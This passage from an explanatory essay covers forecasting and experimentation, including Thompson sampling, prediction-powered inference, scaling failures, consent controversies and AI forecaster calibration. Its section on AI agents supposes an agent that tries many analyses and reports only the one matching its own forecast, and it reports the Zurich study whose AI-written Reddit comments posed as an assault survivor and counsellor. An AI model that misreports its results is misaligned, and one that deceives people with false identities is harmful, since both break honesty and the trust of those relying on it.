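The experiment then randomly assigns half of 6,400 people to get the message. Their completion rate is 1.5 points higher than the other half's, with a standard error of 1. The forecast was 2.5 points above this estimate. Since the forecast and the experiment are both uncertain, a typical gap would be √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points, so this one is unremarkable.

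To update, the team weights the forecast and the result by one over their variances:

(4/4 + 1.5/1) ÷ (1/4 + 1/1) = 2.0 points.

The chance that the messages are worth sending has fallen from 84% to 50%. An overconfident team that had forecast the same 4 points with a standard deviation of 0.5 would update only to 3.5 points and remain almost certain that the messages were worth sending. Yet the gap between its forecast and the experimental result was more than twice as large as its stated uncertainty implied. One such miss could be bad luck, but several would show that the team's ranges are too narrow.

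If the city goes ahead, it can widen the programme in stages. If a message causes a serious problem for one recipient in 2,000, the chance that at least one person has that problem is 22% in a group of 500 and 99% in a group of 10,000. At each stage, some people chosen at random should still not receive the message, so that the team can check whether the effect has lasted.

### Why write the forecast down first?

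Researchers who present a new finding often hear that everybody knew it already. DellaVigna says in *Were those experiment results really so predictable?* (Counts, 2019) that someone would usually have made the same remark about the opposite result. A forecast recorded before the results are known shows whether people actually expected them.

In one experiment, researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and counted how many people tried to return them. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) reports that economists had predicted return rates of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for those with about $13, and 66% for those with about $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. Without the forecasts, a reader could easily have decided afterwards that people obviously take more care over a stranger's money than over an empty wallet.

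Forecasts can also make null results more interesting. Journals rarely publish such results, because researchers normally compare an effect with zero. Suppose experts expect a programme to raise school attendance by 10 points, and a trial finds an effect of 0 with a standard error of 2. The estimate is five standard errors below the forecast, which should change many people's minds even though the trial found no effect. The Social Science Prediction Platform describes a real case in which researchers found no evidence that an intervention made parents invest more in their children, although experts had forecast a notable increase.

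A surprising result isn't necessarily important, though. When Evans and colleagues used the average forecast instead of zero as the null hypothesis, researchers could reject it more often. This may be partly because the forecasts were poor, since almost any result would surprise a bad enough forecaster. A forecast is a useful benchmark only if it represents what well-informed people believed.

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt set up the platform to collect such forecasts. Researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters predict the results before anyone knows them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics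 were more accurate than other forecasters, although expertise in the particular field didn't help. Forecasters who were more confident were less accurate.

The response scale can also affect forecasts. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) describes a pilot that gave 106 forecasters randomly varied versions of a survey. People whose slider ran from −1 to 1 standard deviations predicted an average effect of 0.21, while those whose slider ran from −0.5 to 0.5 predicted 0.12. Only one person chose the narrow slider's maximum, so the cap on high answers does not by itself explain the difference. A team that compares forecasts across studies should therefore use the same scale in each. The pilot also suggested that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for a precise average in similar projects.

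### How well does screening work?

A team can screen ideas well by forecast even if it overestimates all of them, because screening only requires ranking them correctly. Otis tested how well experts rank policies, using 9,295 forecasts that 863 academic experts made about seven large experiments. When two policies aimed at the same outcome, 65% of individual experts correctly picked the one with the larger measured effect. The average forecast of 30 experts picked correctly 86% of the time. Evans and colleagues collected 104 papers containing such forecasts and found that some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing at choosing between policies, but they describe performance in certain tasks as weak to moderate.

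Records from large technology firms show why screening can't replace testing. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke's *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) reports that only about 10–20% of experiments at Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing had positive results. Across Microsoft, about a third of ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. Staff had presumably expected most of these ideas to help, since they built them. If 15% of ideas succeed, a forecaster who gives each one an 80% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.55, compared with 0.13 for one who always says 15%.

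The low success rates are partly specific to these products. Engineers had been improving the search engines for years and had probably already found the easy gains. Some ideas may also have helped too little for the experiments to detect. But some apparent successes must have been luck. Suppose 100 ideas in 1,000 really work and experiments detect 80 of them. If each of the other 900 has a 2.5% chance of looking like a success, there will be about 22 false successes, more than a fifth of all apparent successes. A surprising success is therefore worth retesting before anyone relies on it.

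Screening can also discard good ideas without anyone noticing. Kohavi and Thomke describe a Bing employee's suggestion to change how ad headlines were displayed. Managers gave it a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tried it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. A team that tests only ideas with high forecasts never learns how often its low forecasts are wrong. It could find out by also testing a few rejected ideas, chosen at random.

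### Thompson sampling: predicting and testing at once

An ordinary experiment gives half the participants the worse option until it ends. Thompson sampling instead uses the results so far to decide what each new participant gets. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for medical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) reports that firms including Google, Microsoft and Netflix have used it.

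The algorithm counts successes and failures for each option and uses the counts to calculate how plausible each possible success rate is. For each new person, it draws one plausible rate at random for each option and assigns the option with the highest draw. Each option's chance of being assigned therefore equals the current probability that it is the best one.

Suppose a college is comparing two reminders, A and B, and at first considers every success rate equally plausible for both. The first student gets A and responds, and the second gets B and doesn't. The plausibility of a success rate *x* for A now follows the curve 2*x*, and the probability that B's rate is below *x* is 2*x* − *x*². The probability that A is better is therefore

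∫₀¹ 2*x*(2*x* − *x*²) d*x* = 5/6.

The third student has an 83% chance of getting A. If that student gets A, the fourth student's chance of getting A rises to 90% if the third responds and falls to 70% if not.

A simpler rule would always use the option with the best average so far, but this can leave a college stuck with a poor option that did well early on by luck. Thompson sampling keeps trying options that might still be the best. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in two of five. The algorithm chooses the first about 82% of the time and the third about 18%, but almost never the second, because after 1,000 trials it is very unlikely to be the best.

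A forecasting agent could supply the starting beliefs. If it were 98% sure that A was better, about one in fifty of the first participants would get B. An overconfident agent would learn slowly, but it would keep testing, unlike the agent in the previous section that saw no value in a test.

### What Thompson sampling costs

Williams, Nogas and colleagues used Thompson sampling to choose explanations and hints for students in three university courses (*Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, 2021). The instructors liked being able to give students better material quickly but worried about what they could conclude from the data. The researchers therefore simulated experiments with two options, comparing Thompson sampling with equal random assignment. When the options were equally good, a standard test wrongly reported a difference in up to 13% of experiments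 with Thompson sampling, compared with 5% with equal assignment. When the success rates were 45% and 55%, the test detected the difference 56% of the time with Thompson sampling, compared with 80% with equal assignment.

The false alarms arise much like the accidental hits in Music Lab. An option that does badly early on by chance gets fewer participants, so little new data corrects its average, and it looks worse than it is. When an option does well early on by chance, it gets more participants, and their results correct the error. Real differences are harder to detect because the estimate for the less-used option rests on few people.

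These problems are hard to fix afterwards. Williams and colleagues tried giving more weight to results from participants who had been unlikely to get the option they were assigned. This reduced the bias but barely improved the error rates. They also tried a test designed around the algorithm's behaviour, which brought false alarms back to 5% but detected the real difference only 17% of the time.

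Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, found a similar trade-off in a family of algorithms that assign options by a fixed formula instead of random draws. More exploration reduces the bias but gives participants a worse option more often. For one standard algorithm, the bias is most troublesome when several options tie for best. In that case, the bias relative to the ordinary margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log *T*), where *T* is the number of participants, so going from a thousand participants to a million would reduce it by only about 29%.

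The choice between Thompson sampling and an equal split depends on how the result will be used. Detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 participants. Giving half of them the worse option leads to about 39 fewer successes than giving everyone the better one, so Thompson sampling could gain at most about 39 successes. If the college only has to pick a reminder for next year, it can pick the one that did better in the experiment, even if a test can't confirm the difference. But if the better option is expensive, or other colleges will rely on the finding, clear evidence may matter more than those 39 successes.

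*Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Rafferty, Villar and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise that assigns people equally when the options seem about equally good and uses Thompson sampling when one seems clearly better. Participants lose little from equal assignment when the options are similar, which is also when it is most useful for avoiding false alarms.

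### Prediction-powered inference

A language model can predict thousands of people's answers cheaply, but its predictions may be biased. A survey of people is less likely to have that problem, but it costs more. Prediction-powered inference, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced in the journal *Science*, combines the two. The estimate is

average prediction in a large sample + average of (actual answer − prediction) in a small human sample.

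Suppose a model predicts from the profiles of 10,000 residents that 62% of them support a new bus lane. The city then asks 200 randomly chosen residents and finds that support is 7 percentage points lower than the model predicted for those same 200 people. Subtracting this difference from the original prediction gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

If *N* is the number of predictions in the large sample and *n* the number of people in a separate human sample, then

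variance of the estimate = (variance of predictions ÷ *N*) + (variance of prediction errors ÷ *n*).

Without the model, the estimate's variance would be the variance of the answers divided by *n*. When *N* is very large, the predictions therefore help only if the errors vary less than the answers. A constant error, such as predictions that are 7 points too high for everyone, does no harm because the correction removes it. But a model that gives every resident the same 62% chance of support doesn't help, because the correction replaces 0.62 with the average of the 200 human answers.

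Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. To prevent this, statisticians multiply the predictions by a factor, estimated from the human sample, that is close to zero when the predictions are useless. With the best factor and a very large *N*, the variance is 1 − *r*² times what it would be without the model, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and answers. The table shows how many people a survey without a model would need to match the precision of a survey of 200 people with one. The middle column assumes that predictions vary as much as answers.

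| Correlation between predictions and answers | Equivalent sample without the factor | Equivalent sample with the best factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 556 |

The forecasts must correlate with outcomes across individuals, and individuals are hard to predict. With an R² of 0.19, the best achieved for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, an experiment on 200 people would be about as precise as one on 247 people without forecasts. A high correlation between predicted and actual treatment effects, such as GPT-4 achieved on survey experiments, doesn't guarantee a large reduction in sample size, because it is weak evidence of how well the model distinguishes one person from another.

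The method also requires the human sample to represent the large one. If the 200 residents all lived near the bus lane, the correction could be wrong for the rest of the city. The model must not have learned from these residents' answers, because its errors would then look smaller than they are.

In an experiment, researchers need human answers under both conditions, because the model's error may differ between them. Suppose a model predicts 62% support among people who read a leaflet and 56% among those who don't, an effect of 6 points. If both predictions are 7 points too high, the true effect is still 6 points. If the prediction is 7 points too high with the leaflet and 3 points too high without it, the true effect is only 2 points.

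Van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* develops this approach for randomised experiments in which researchers have predictions for all participants and human outcomes for only some. Under stated conditions, the approach gives unbiased estimates of the average treatment effect even in small samples, however inaccurate the model is. The paper also shows when different ways of using the predictions improve precision, and its software helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

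How much forecasts improve an experiment depends on what researchers already know about the participants. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reports that on a technology platform, a language model's predictions from users' earlier activity added little once researchers had the outcome's value from before the experiment. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports better results from another method. Its calibrated predictions reduced variance and made it easier to detect differences in how people respond, though in simulations modelled on a real trial rather than in a new experiment.

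### What AI agents do in the cycle

Researchers already use language models for simulated pilots, which are trial runs with artificial participants. Luke Hewitt, who helped test GPT-4 on survey experiments, says in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) that he would simulate a study on climate attitudes or trust in vaccines before running it. A simulation used only to choose the wording or conditions doesn't have to be very accurate, because the human experiment still provides the result. David Broska, who works on combining human and simulated answers, recommends a small pilot with both people and a model. The pilot shows how well the model's answers match people's, and therefore how many people the main study needs.

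Agents can also propose hypotheses. *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) describes a system that suggests causes of a social outcome, creates simulated people who differ in those causes, and runs and analyses the experiment. The researchers tried it on a negotiation, a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction. When they asked the language model directly to predict the results of these simulations, it predicted the direction of effects well but not their size. It also predicted auction prices badly, although the simulated auctions closely matched economic theory. Running the simulations thus produced information that the model couldn't give when asked directly. However, the system tested its hypotheses only on simulated people.

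*Virtuous Machines* (2025) goes further and describes an AI system that ran experiments with real participants. The system designed three psychology studies, on visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. It collected new data online from 288 people, wrote the analysis code in sessions of more than eight hours, and produced complete manuscripts. Its developers judged its reasoning and methods comparable to those of experienced researchers, but found weaknesses in conceptual nuance and in how it interpreted theory. The studies used short laboratory-style tasks. An agent trying to change people's behavior over several months would also have to deal with participants who drop out, staff who depart from the plan and officials who want an early answer.

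An agent that carries out the whole cycle also scores its own forecasts. It could try many analyses and report the one that agrees with its forecast, even if nobody told it to. Human researchers are tempted to do the same. The remedy for both is to register the forecast, the outcome and the method of analysis before the data arrive, and to have someone else do the scoring.

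## When can an experiment on people not settle the question?

An experiment measures an intervention's effect on the people who took part, at one time and place and with one set of staff. An official choosing a policy usually needs to know how it will affect other people later, when different staff run it. A trial can be a poor guide to that, and some questions cannot be tested with a trial at all.

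### From a trial to a programme

In northern Bangladesh, many landless families go short of food each autumn before the main harvest. Some send a member to work elsewhere in the country, but others can't afford the journey. A programme called No Lean Season offered families a small loan to pay for it. In trials in 2008 and 2014, the offer raised the share of households that sent a migrant by 25–40 percentage points, from about 35%. The programme then grew to over 150,000 households a year, and researchers tested it again by choosing at random which villages could get loans. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2022), in *External Validity and Implementation at Scale*, a preliminary draft, found an effect of only 6 points. It was 12 points in the two districts where the earlier trials took place and zero in six new ones.

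Mitchell and colleagues think the loan officers contributed a lot to the decline in the original districts. The lender judged officers by how many loans they made, and each officer now had far more families to reach. The safest customers were people who already planned to travel. But the loan makes a difference only to families who would travel with it and stay home without it, and nobody can tell by looking which families these are.

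Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35 of a village's 100 families would travel anyway, 30 would travel only with a loan and 35 would never travel. Offering every family a loan raises migration from 35% to 65%. If the officers reach only 50 families and start with the 35 who would travel anyway, about seven of the other 15 will travel because of the loan. Migration then rises by only about 7 points, even though the officers can report about 42 loans, each followed by a journey.

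*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that only just over half of the families who should have received an offer in 2018 remembered one. Those who did tended to be the kind of family that travels anyway. This fits the explanation, although people who travelled may also remember a travel loan better. The explanation doesn't account for why the loans didn't work in the new districts. These border the old ones, and families there had similar incomes, education and histories of migration. A forecaster with all these records would have expected the loans to work there too.

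Mitchell and colleagues also cite a review by the economist Eva Vivalt, which found that larger development programmes tend to have smaller effects. Forecasters should therefore expect a programme to have a smaller effect after it is expanded than it had in the trial. In Bangladesh, researchers needed another experiment to find out how much smaller the effect was.

### When participants affect one another

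Comparing two groups gives the right answer only if treating one group doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Suppose 200 people are looking for work in a town with 100 vacancies, and a programme coaches half of them. If 60 of the coached people find jobs and 40 of the others do, the experiment shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But the town has only 100 vacancies, so coaching everybody would leave the employment rate at 50%.

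Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed an experiment to measure displacement among young, educated job seekers in France. For each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of job seekers would get help finding work (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which individuals would get it. This let them compare people who got no help in markets where many others did with people in markets where nobody did. They concluded that the programme's gains came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help.

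Interference can also make an effect look too small. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changes the emotional tone of Facebook posts in the city where it falls, and of posts by friends in other cities where it is dry. If an experiment cheers up some users whose friends are in the control group, the friends may cheer up too, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

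Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole villages or towns, as they did in Bangladesh. But people still travel and trade between them, and there are far fewer villages and towns to randomise than people.

### A policy for everyone

A small trial leaves prices, laws and customs as they were. If a city gives rent vouchers to 200 families, rents will hardly move, but if it gives them to every poor family, landlords may raise rents and keep much of the money. A two-year trial of a basic income can't show how attitudes to work would change if everyone grew up with one.

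In Bangladesh, thousands of extra migrants could have pushed down wages where they went, or taken jobs from other migrants. The researchers looked for this by leaving some villages without loans in areas where most villages had them. If anything, these villages sent slightly more migrants. But the programme reached only about 5% of the region's population, and a much larger one might still have lowered wages.

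Political reactions depend on scale too. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested the effect of giving primary schools an extra teacher on a short-term contract. They randomly divided 192 schools into three equal groups. One group got no extra teacher. The charity World Vision managed the teachers in the second group and the government managed them in the third, on identical contracts. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity, but the effect under the government was indistinguishable from zero.

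The government was also planning to hire 18,000 such teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues suspect that the dispute made teachers in the government's schools doubt that they had to work well to keep their jobs, but they call this explanation tentative. The government also paid its teachers later and visited its schools less often than the charity did. A trial run only by the charity would have missed these problems. The ministry hired the 18,000 teachers before the trial ended.

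### Small effects

Many policies have small effects that are still worth having, but small effects are expensive to detect. If a share rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% requires 7.84 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group.

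| Rise to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| 50% to 50.1% | 3.9 million |

Randomising whole towns to avoid interference raises these numbers further, because people in the same town tend to have similar outcomes. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of any two of them, the experiment needs 11 times as many people, or about 430 towns in each group to detect a one-point rise. Rare outcomes also require large experiments, and detecting that a policy halves a risk of one in 10,000 takes about 470,000 people in each group.

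An experiment that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. With 1,000 people in each group and a share near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about plus or minus 4.4 percentage points. A policy that persuades one person in fifty, a 2-point effect, could easily be missed.

### Events that nobody can randomise

No government would let researchers start wars at random to study their effects. A constitutional change may do no such harm, but a country can't go through the same years both with and without the change. Britain left the European Union in 2020, for example, so nobody can observe how it would have fared since then had it stayed. Even if 20 countries agreed to let chance decide which ten got a new constitution, the formula above implies that the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in the share of stable governments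 from 20% to over 70%.

Past cases give a base rate, but there are often few of them, and the countries that chose a reform may differ from those that didn't. If 20 countries have tried a reform and none has collapsed, the risk of collapse could still be 14%, since at that risk there would be no collapse in 20 countries about 5% of the time. To estimate the effect of Brexit, economists can compare Britain with a weighted average of countries whose economies had moved like Britain's before the 2016 referendum. But other shocks can affect Britain and those countries differently, and the Covid pandemic arrived within weeks of Britain's departure.

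Chance sometimes decides a large event. Whether an assassin's bullet kills a leader can depend on a few centimetres, so researchers can compare countries where the leader died with those where the leader survived. Such cases are rare, and the results may not apply to leaders who lose power in other ways.

Researchers can also test a single step in an argument. Suppose a government believes that announcing generous peace terms will win over the enemy's public, that the public will then press its leaders to accept them, and that the leaders will give in. If each step has an 80% chance of working once the previous one has, the plan has a 51% chance of working. A survey experiment could test the first step. If a good result raised that step's chance to 95%, the plan's chance would rise only to 61%. If a bad result lowered it to 20%, the plan's chance would fall to 13%. Testing one step can therefore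 be enough to reject a plan, but a good result leaves the other steps as uncertain as before.

### Two experiments without consent

Some experiments are possible but wrong to run, or at least wrong to run secretly. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group's news feeds and some posts containing negative words from another's. It hid a similar number of posts at random from control groups.

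People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 51%, and Facebook could detect them because it had about 155,000 people in each group. The paper gives the smallest effect as 0.001, but its test statistic implies about 0.01. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on a network used by so many people. However, they measured only the words people posted, and people may adopt their friends' tone without feeling any different.

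Nobody had asked the users for permission. Kramer and colleagues argued that people had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University's ethics board decided that its rules did not cover the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended publication in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, noting that the usual American rules did not bind a private company. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

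From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to someone who has changed their view. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI's posts were three to six times as persuasive as people's. The researchers checked comments before posting them, but according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots still posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

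These false identities also weaken the finding. If a reader trusts a comment because a trauma counsellor seems to have written it, they may award the delta more because of the lie than the argument. A fair comparison would also need people and AI to answer the same kinds of posts with the same effort.

The moderators of the Reddit forum learned of the experiment with AI-generated comments only when the researchers told them afterwards. They complained that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025), and said that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum without experimenting on unwilling people. Reddit threatened legal action and called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, 2025).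 The university initially stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish.

Secrecy can be scientifically useful because people may argue differently if they know they are talking to an AI. But researchers could recruit volunteers who agree that some of the commenters may be AIs, without saying which. The experiment would be somewhat less realistic, but nobody would take part unwillingly. To study emotional contagion, Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed what a sample of Twitter users saw and wrote, without manipulating anyone, and used a statistical model to allow for some other explanations. This gives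 weaker evidence than an experiment, because friends may write alike for reasons that the model leaves out.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Some people object to experiments even when they involve no deception. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, told participants about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director would print the checklist on every doctor's badge, others that the director would hang it on a poster in every treatment room, and others that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other and compare the results. On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, participants gave the badge an average of 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74.

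Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people and found a similar pattern for most of the topics they tried, including retirement plans and self-driving cars, though not for basic income. Healthcare workers reacted much as other people did. In the four studies where they analysed people's reasons, 18% of those who rated an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a single policy made this complaint, although the policy descriptions didn't mention consent either. Others thought experts should already know what works.

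Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the result. Suppose 20% of people object only to the badge and another 20% only to the poster. Then 40% have a reason to object to an experiment that uses both, even if nobody dislikes experiments as such. Dietvorst and colleagues say correcting for this removes the effect in the seven scenarios they tested. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, replied with studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment. In these studies, people often objected to the experiment while approving of both policies.

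It remains unsettled how general experiment aversion is. A later project reproduced the original effect but concluded from six modified versions that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reject that conclusion in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, partly because the modified versions changed several things about the original scenarios.

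Meyer and colleagues use their results to defend experiments. They argue that a director who gives every doctor a badge without testing it is also trying something uncertain on patients, but will learn less. They cite the education company Pearson, which was criticised for randomly varying whether its software showed students encouraging messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so a company that had trusted its instincts might have given everyone the worse version.

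This defence is strong when somebody will impose one of two acceptable policies anyway, as with the hospital checklist. It applies only partly to Facebook's experiment. The company already chose which posts people saw, but users hadn't agreed to let it hide cheerful posts to find out whether their mood would fall. The defence doesn't apply to the Zurich study, because bots that pose as assault survivors would be objectionable outside an experiment too. Meyer and colleagues also warn that officials who expect objections may avoid experiments or run them secretly.

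### Forecasting without a test

When no acceptable test exists, somebody still has to decide, and an imprecise forecast can help. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50. It is worth taking if the risk is above 2%, so forecasters who can't agree whether the risk is 5% or 15% can still agree to take it. If their estimates run from 1% to 10%, the forecast doesn't settle the decision, and they should report the whole range, because a single figure of 4% would hide that the precaution might not be worth its cost.

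A forecast can also show which choice would do the least harm if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a permanent reform has a 70% chance of success, and would gain 10 if it succeeds and lose 20 if it fails. Its expected gain is 1. A weaker version that parliament can repeal might gain 8 or lose 3, for an expected gain of 4.7. If the chance of success is really 50%, the permanent reform has an expected loss of 5, while the weaker one still has an expected gain of 2.5.

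Forecasters can also state in advance what should happen early on if they are right. A government that expects a new currency to win trust might forecast how much of their savings people will move abroad in the first three months. An accurate forecast for those months would be only weak evidence about the next ten years. But if far more money leaves than forecast, the government has a reason to reconsider while it may still be able to change course.

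## Why do capable forecasting agents become overconfident?

When nobody can run a test, a decision depends on the forecast and the forecaster's stated confidence. An agent that gives a probability of 95% where 75% would be right may lead a government to skip a precaution. It may also assign no value to a test that would have exposed its error. Several research groups have measured whether AI forecasters' probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, and found both overconfidence and underconfidence.

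### Too sure or too cautious?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five language models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled in October and November 2025. Nel showed the models only each question and the rules for settling it, and instructed them to answer yes or no, state a confidence, and be calibrated.

| Model | Average confidence in its answer | Answers that were right | Wrong answers when over 90% confident |
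|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% |

All five were too confident, by between 5 and 16 percentage points on average. Nel's ranking of GPT-5.2 as by far the worst calibrated is probably an artefact of how the model read the prompt. The prompt asked how confident the model was that the answer was yes, but GPT-5.2 probably stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. It gave a figure below 50% only once, yet it must often have answered no, because only 40% of the correct answers were yes and it got 65% right. If so, the ranking counts "no, 95% sure" as a 95% forecast of yes. The figures in the table don't depend on how a model read the question.

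Alur and colleagues found underconfidence instead in their system, which searches the news and averages ten draft forecasts. They describe models that forecast 60% when the true chance is nearer 85%. Their correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. It lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Almost the same correction worked best for the superforecasters' forecasts, so underconfidence is not unique to AI.

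Averaging may cause some of the underconfidence. Suppose half the drafts find a decisive news article and say 95%, while the other half miss it and say 60%. The average is about 78%, although anyone who had read the article would say 95%. A single forecast doesn't have this problem, which may be why sharpening failed in a later test by the same laboratory. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied this type of correction to forecasts from GPT-5.1, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse.

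Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful knowledge. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), every model tested was better calibrated than the market prices it was compared with, but even the model with the best betting returns would have lost money.

Results also vary by subject, in ways a user could not easily allow for. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.10 and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.23, worse than the base rate's 0.22 on the whole set. On weather the two models were about equal. These figures show that a newer model is not always a safer choice, but they can't show where a model is overconfident, because 34 questions are few and a Brier score mixes calibration with the difficulty of the questions.

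The evidence on time horizons is weaker. *LEAP* compares having a model weigh each item of evidence separately with asking it for a forecast in one step. The one-step forecasts were more overconfident at every horizon, and the difference grew from 13 to 23 percentage points as the horizon lengthened. This difference doesn't show how overconfident the better method becomes at longer horizons.

### Rewarding only right answers

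Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and a model answers yes with probability p. Its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest when p is 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards always saying yes, and a probability read off from its answers would be 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) accordingly expects such training to produce overconfident models. The reward also makes guessing free. Admitting ignorance earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average.

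If the model states its confidence separately, this reward doesn't depend on it, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is penalized no more than one given with 51%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that calibration can therefore get worse even while accuracy improves. Nel's results fit this explanation, since the three models described as reasoning-enhanced had the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy (12 to 16 points, against 5 and 9 for the other two). But the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, which could also explain the gaps.

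Many developers also train models to give answers that people rate highly, but the effect of this human feedback on confidence is less clear. Alur and colleagues suspect that it makes models hedge, while Nel suspects that it makes them sound sure. Both could be right about different models, because raters may reward caution on some questions and confidence on others.

### The best-looking option

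An agent can become overconfident even if none of its individual estimates is biased. Suppose it compares ten programmes that all have no effect, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest estimate will be about 3 points on average, so an agent that picks the programme with the highest estimate will expect a gain of about 3 points when the true gain is zero. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

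The curse gets worse as an agent compares more options. The best-looking of two worthless programmes appears to be worth about 1.1 points, and the best-looking of a hundred about 5. A more capable agent can think of more options, so the results of its choices will fall further short of its estimates unless those estimates also become more accurate. The curse adds to any general tendency to overestimate effects, such as the one GPT-4 showed when predicting survey experiments.

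The agent can correct for this by shrinking every estimate towards the average before choosing. If the programmes' true values and the errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of 2, the agent should halve each estimate's distance from the average. The highest of ten estimates is then about 4.4 points above average before shrinking and 2.2 after, and the chosen programme's true value will, on average, match the shrunken estimate. But the agent has to know how much the true values vary. If it assumes that some programmes are excellent when none is, it will shrink too little.

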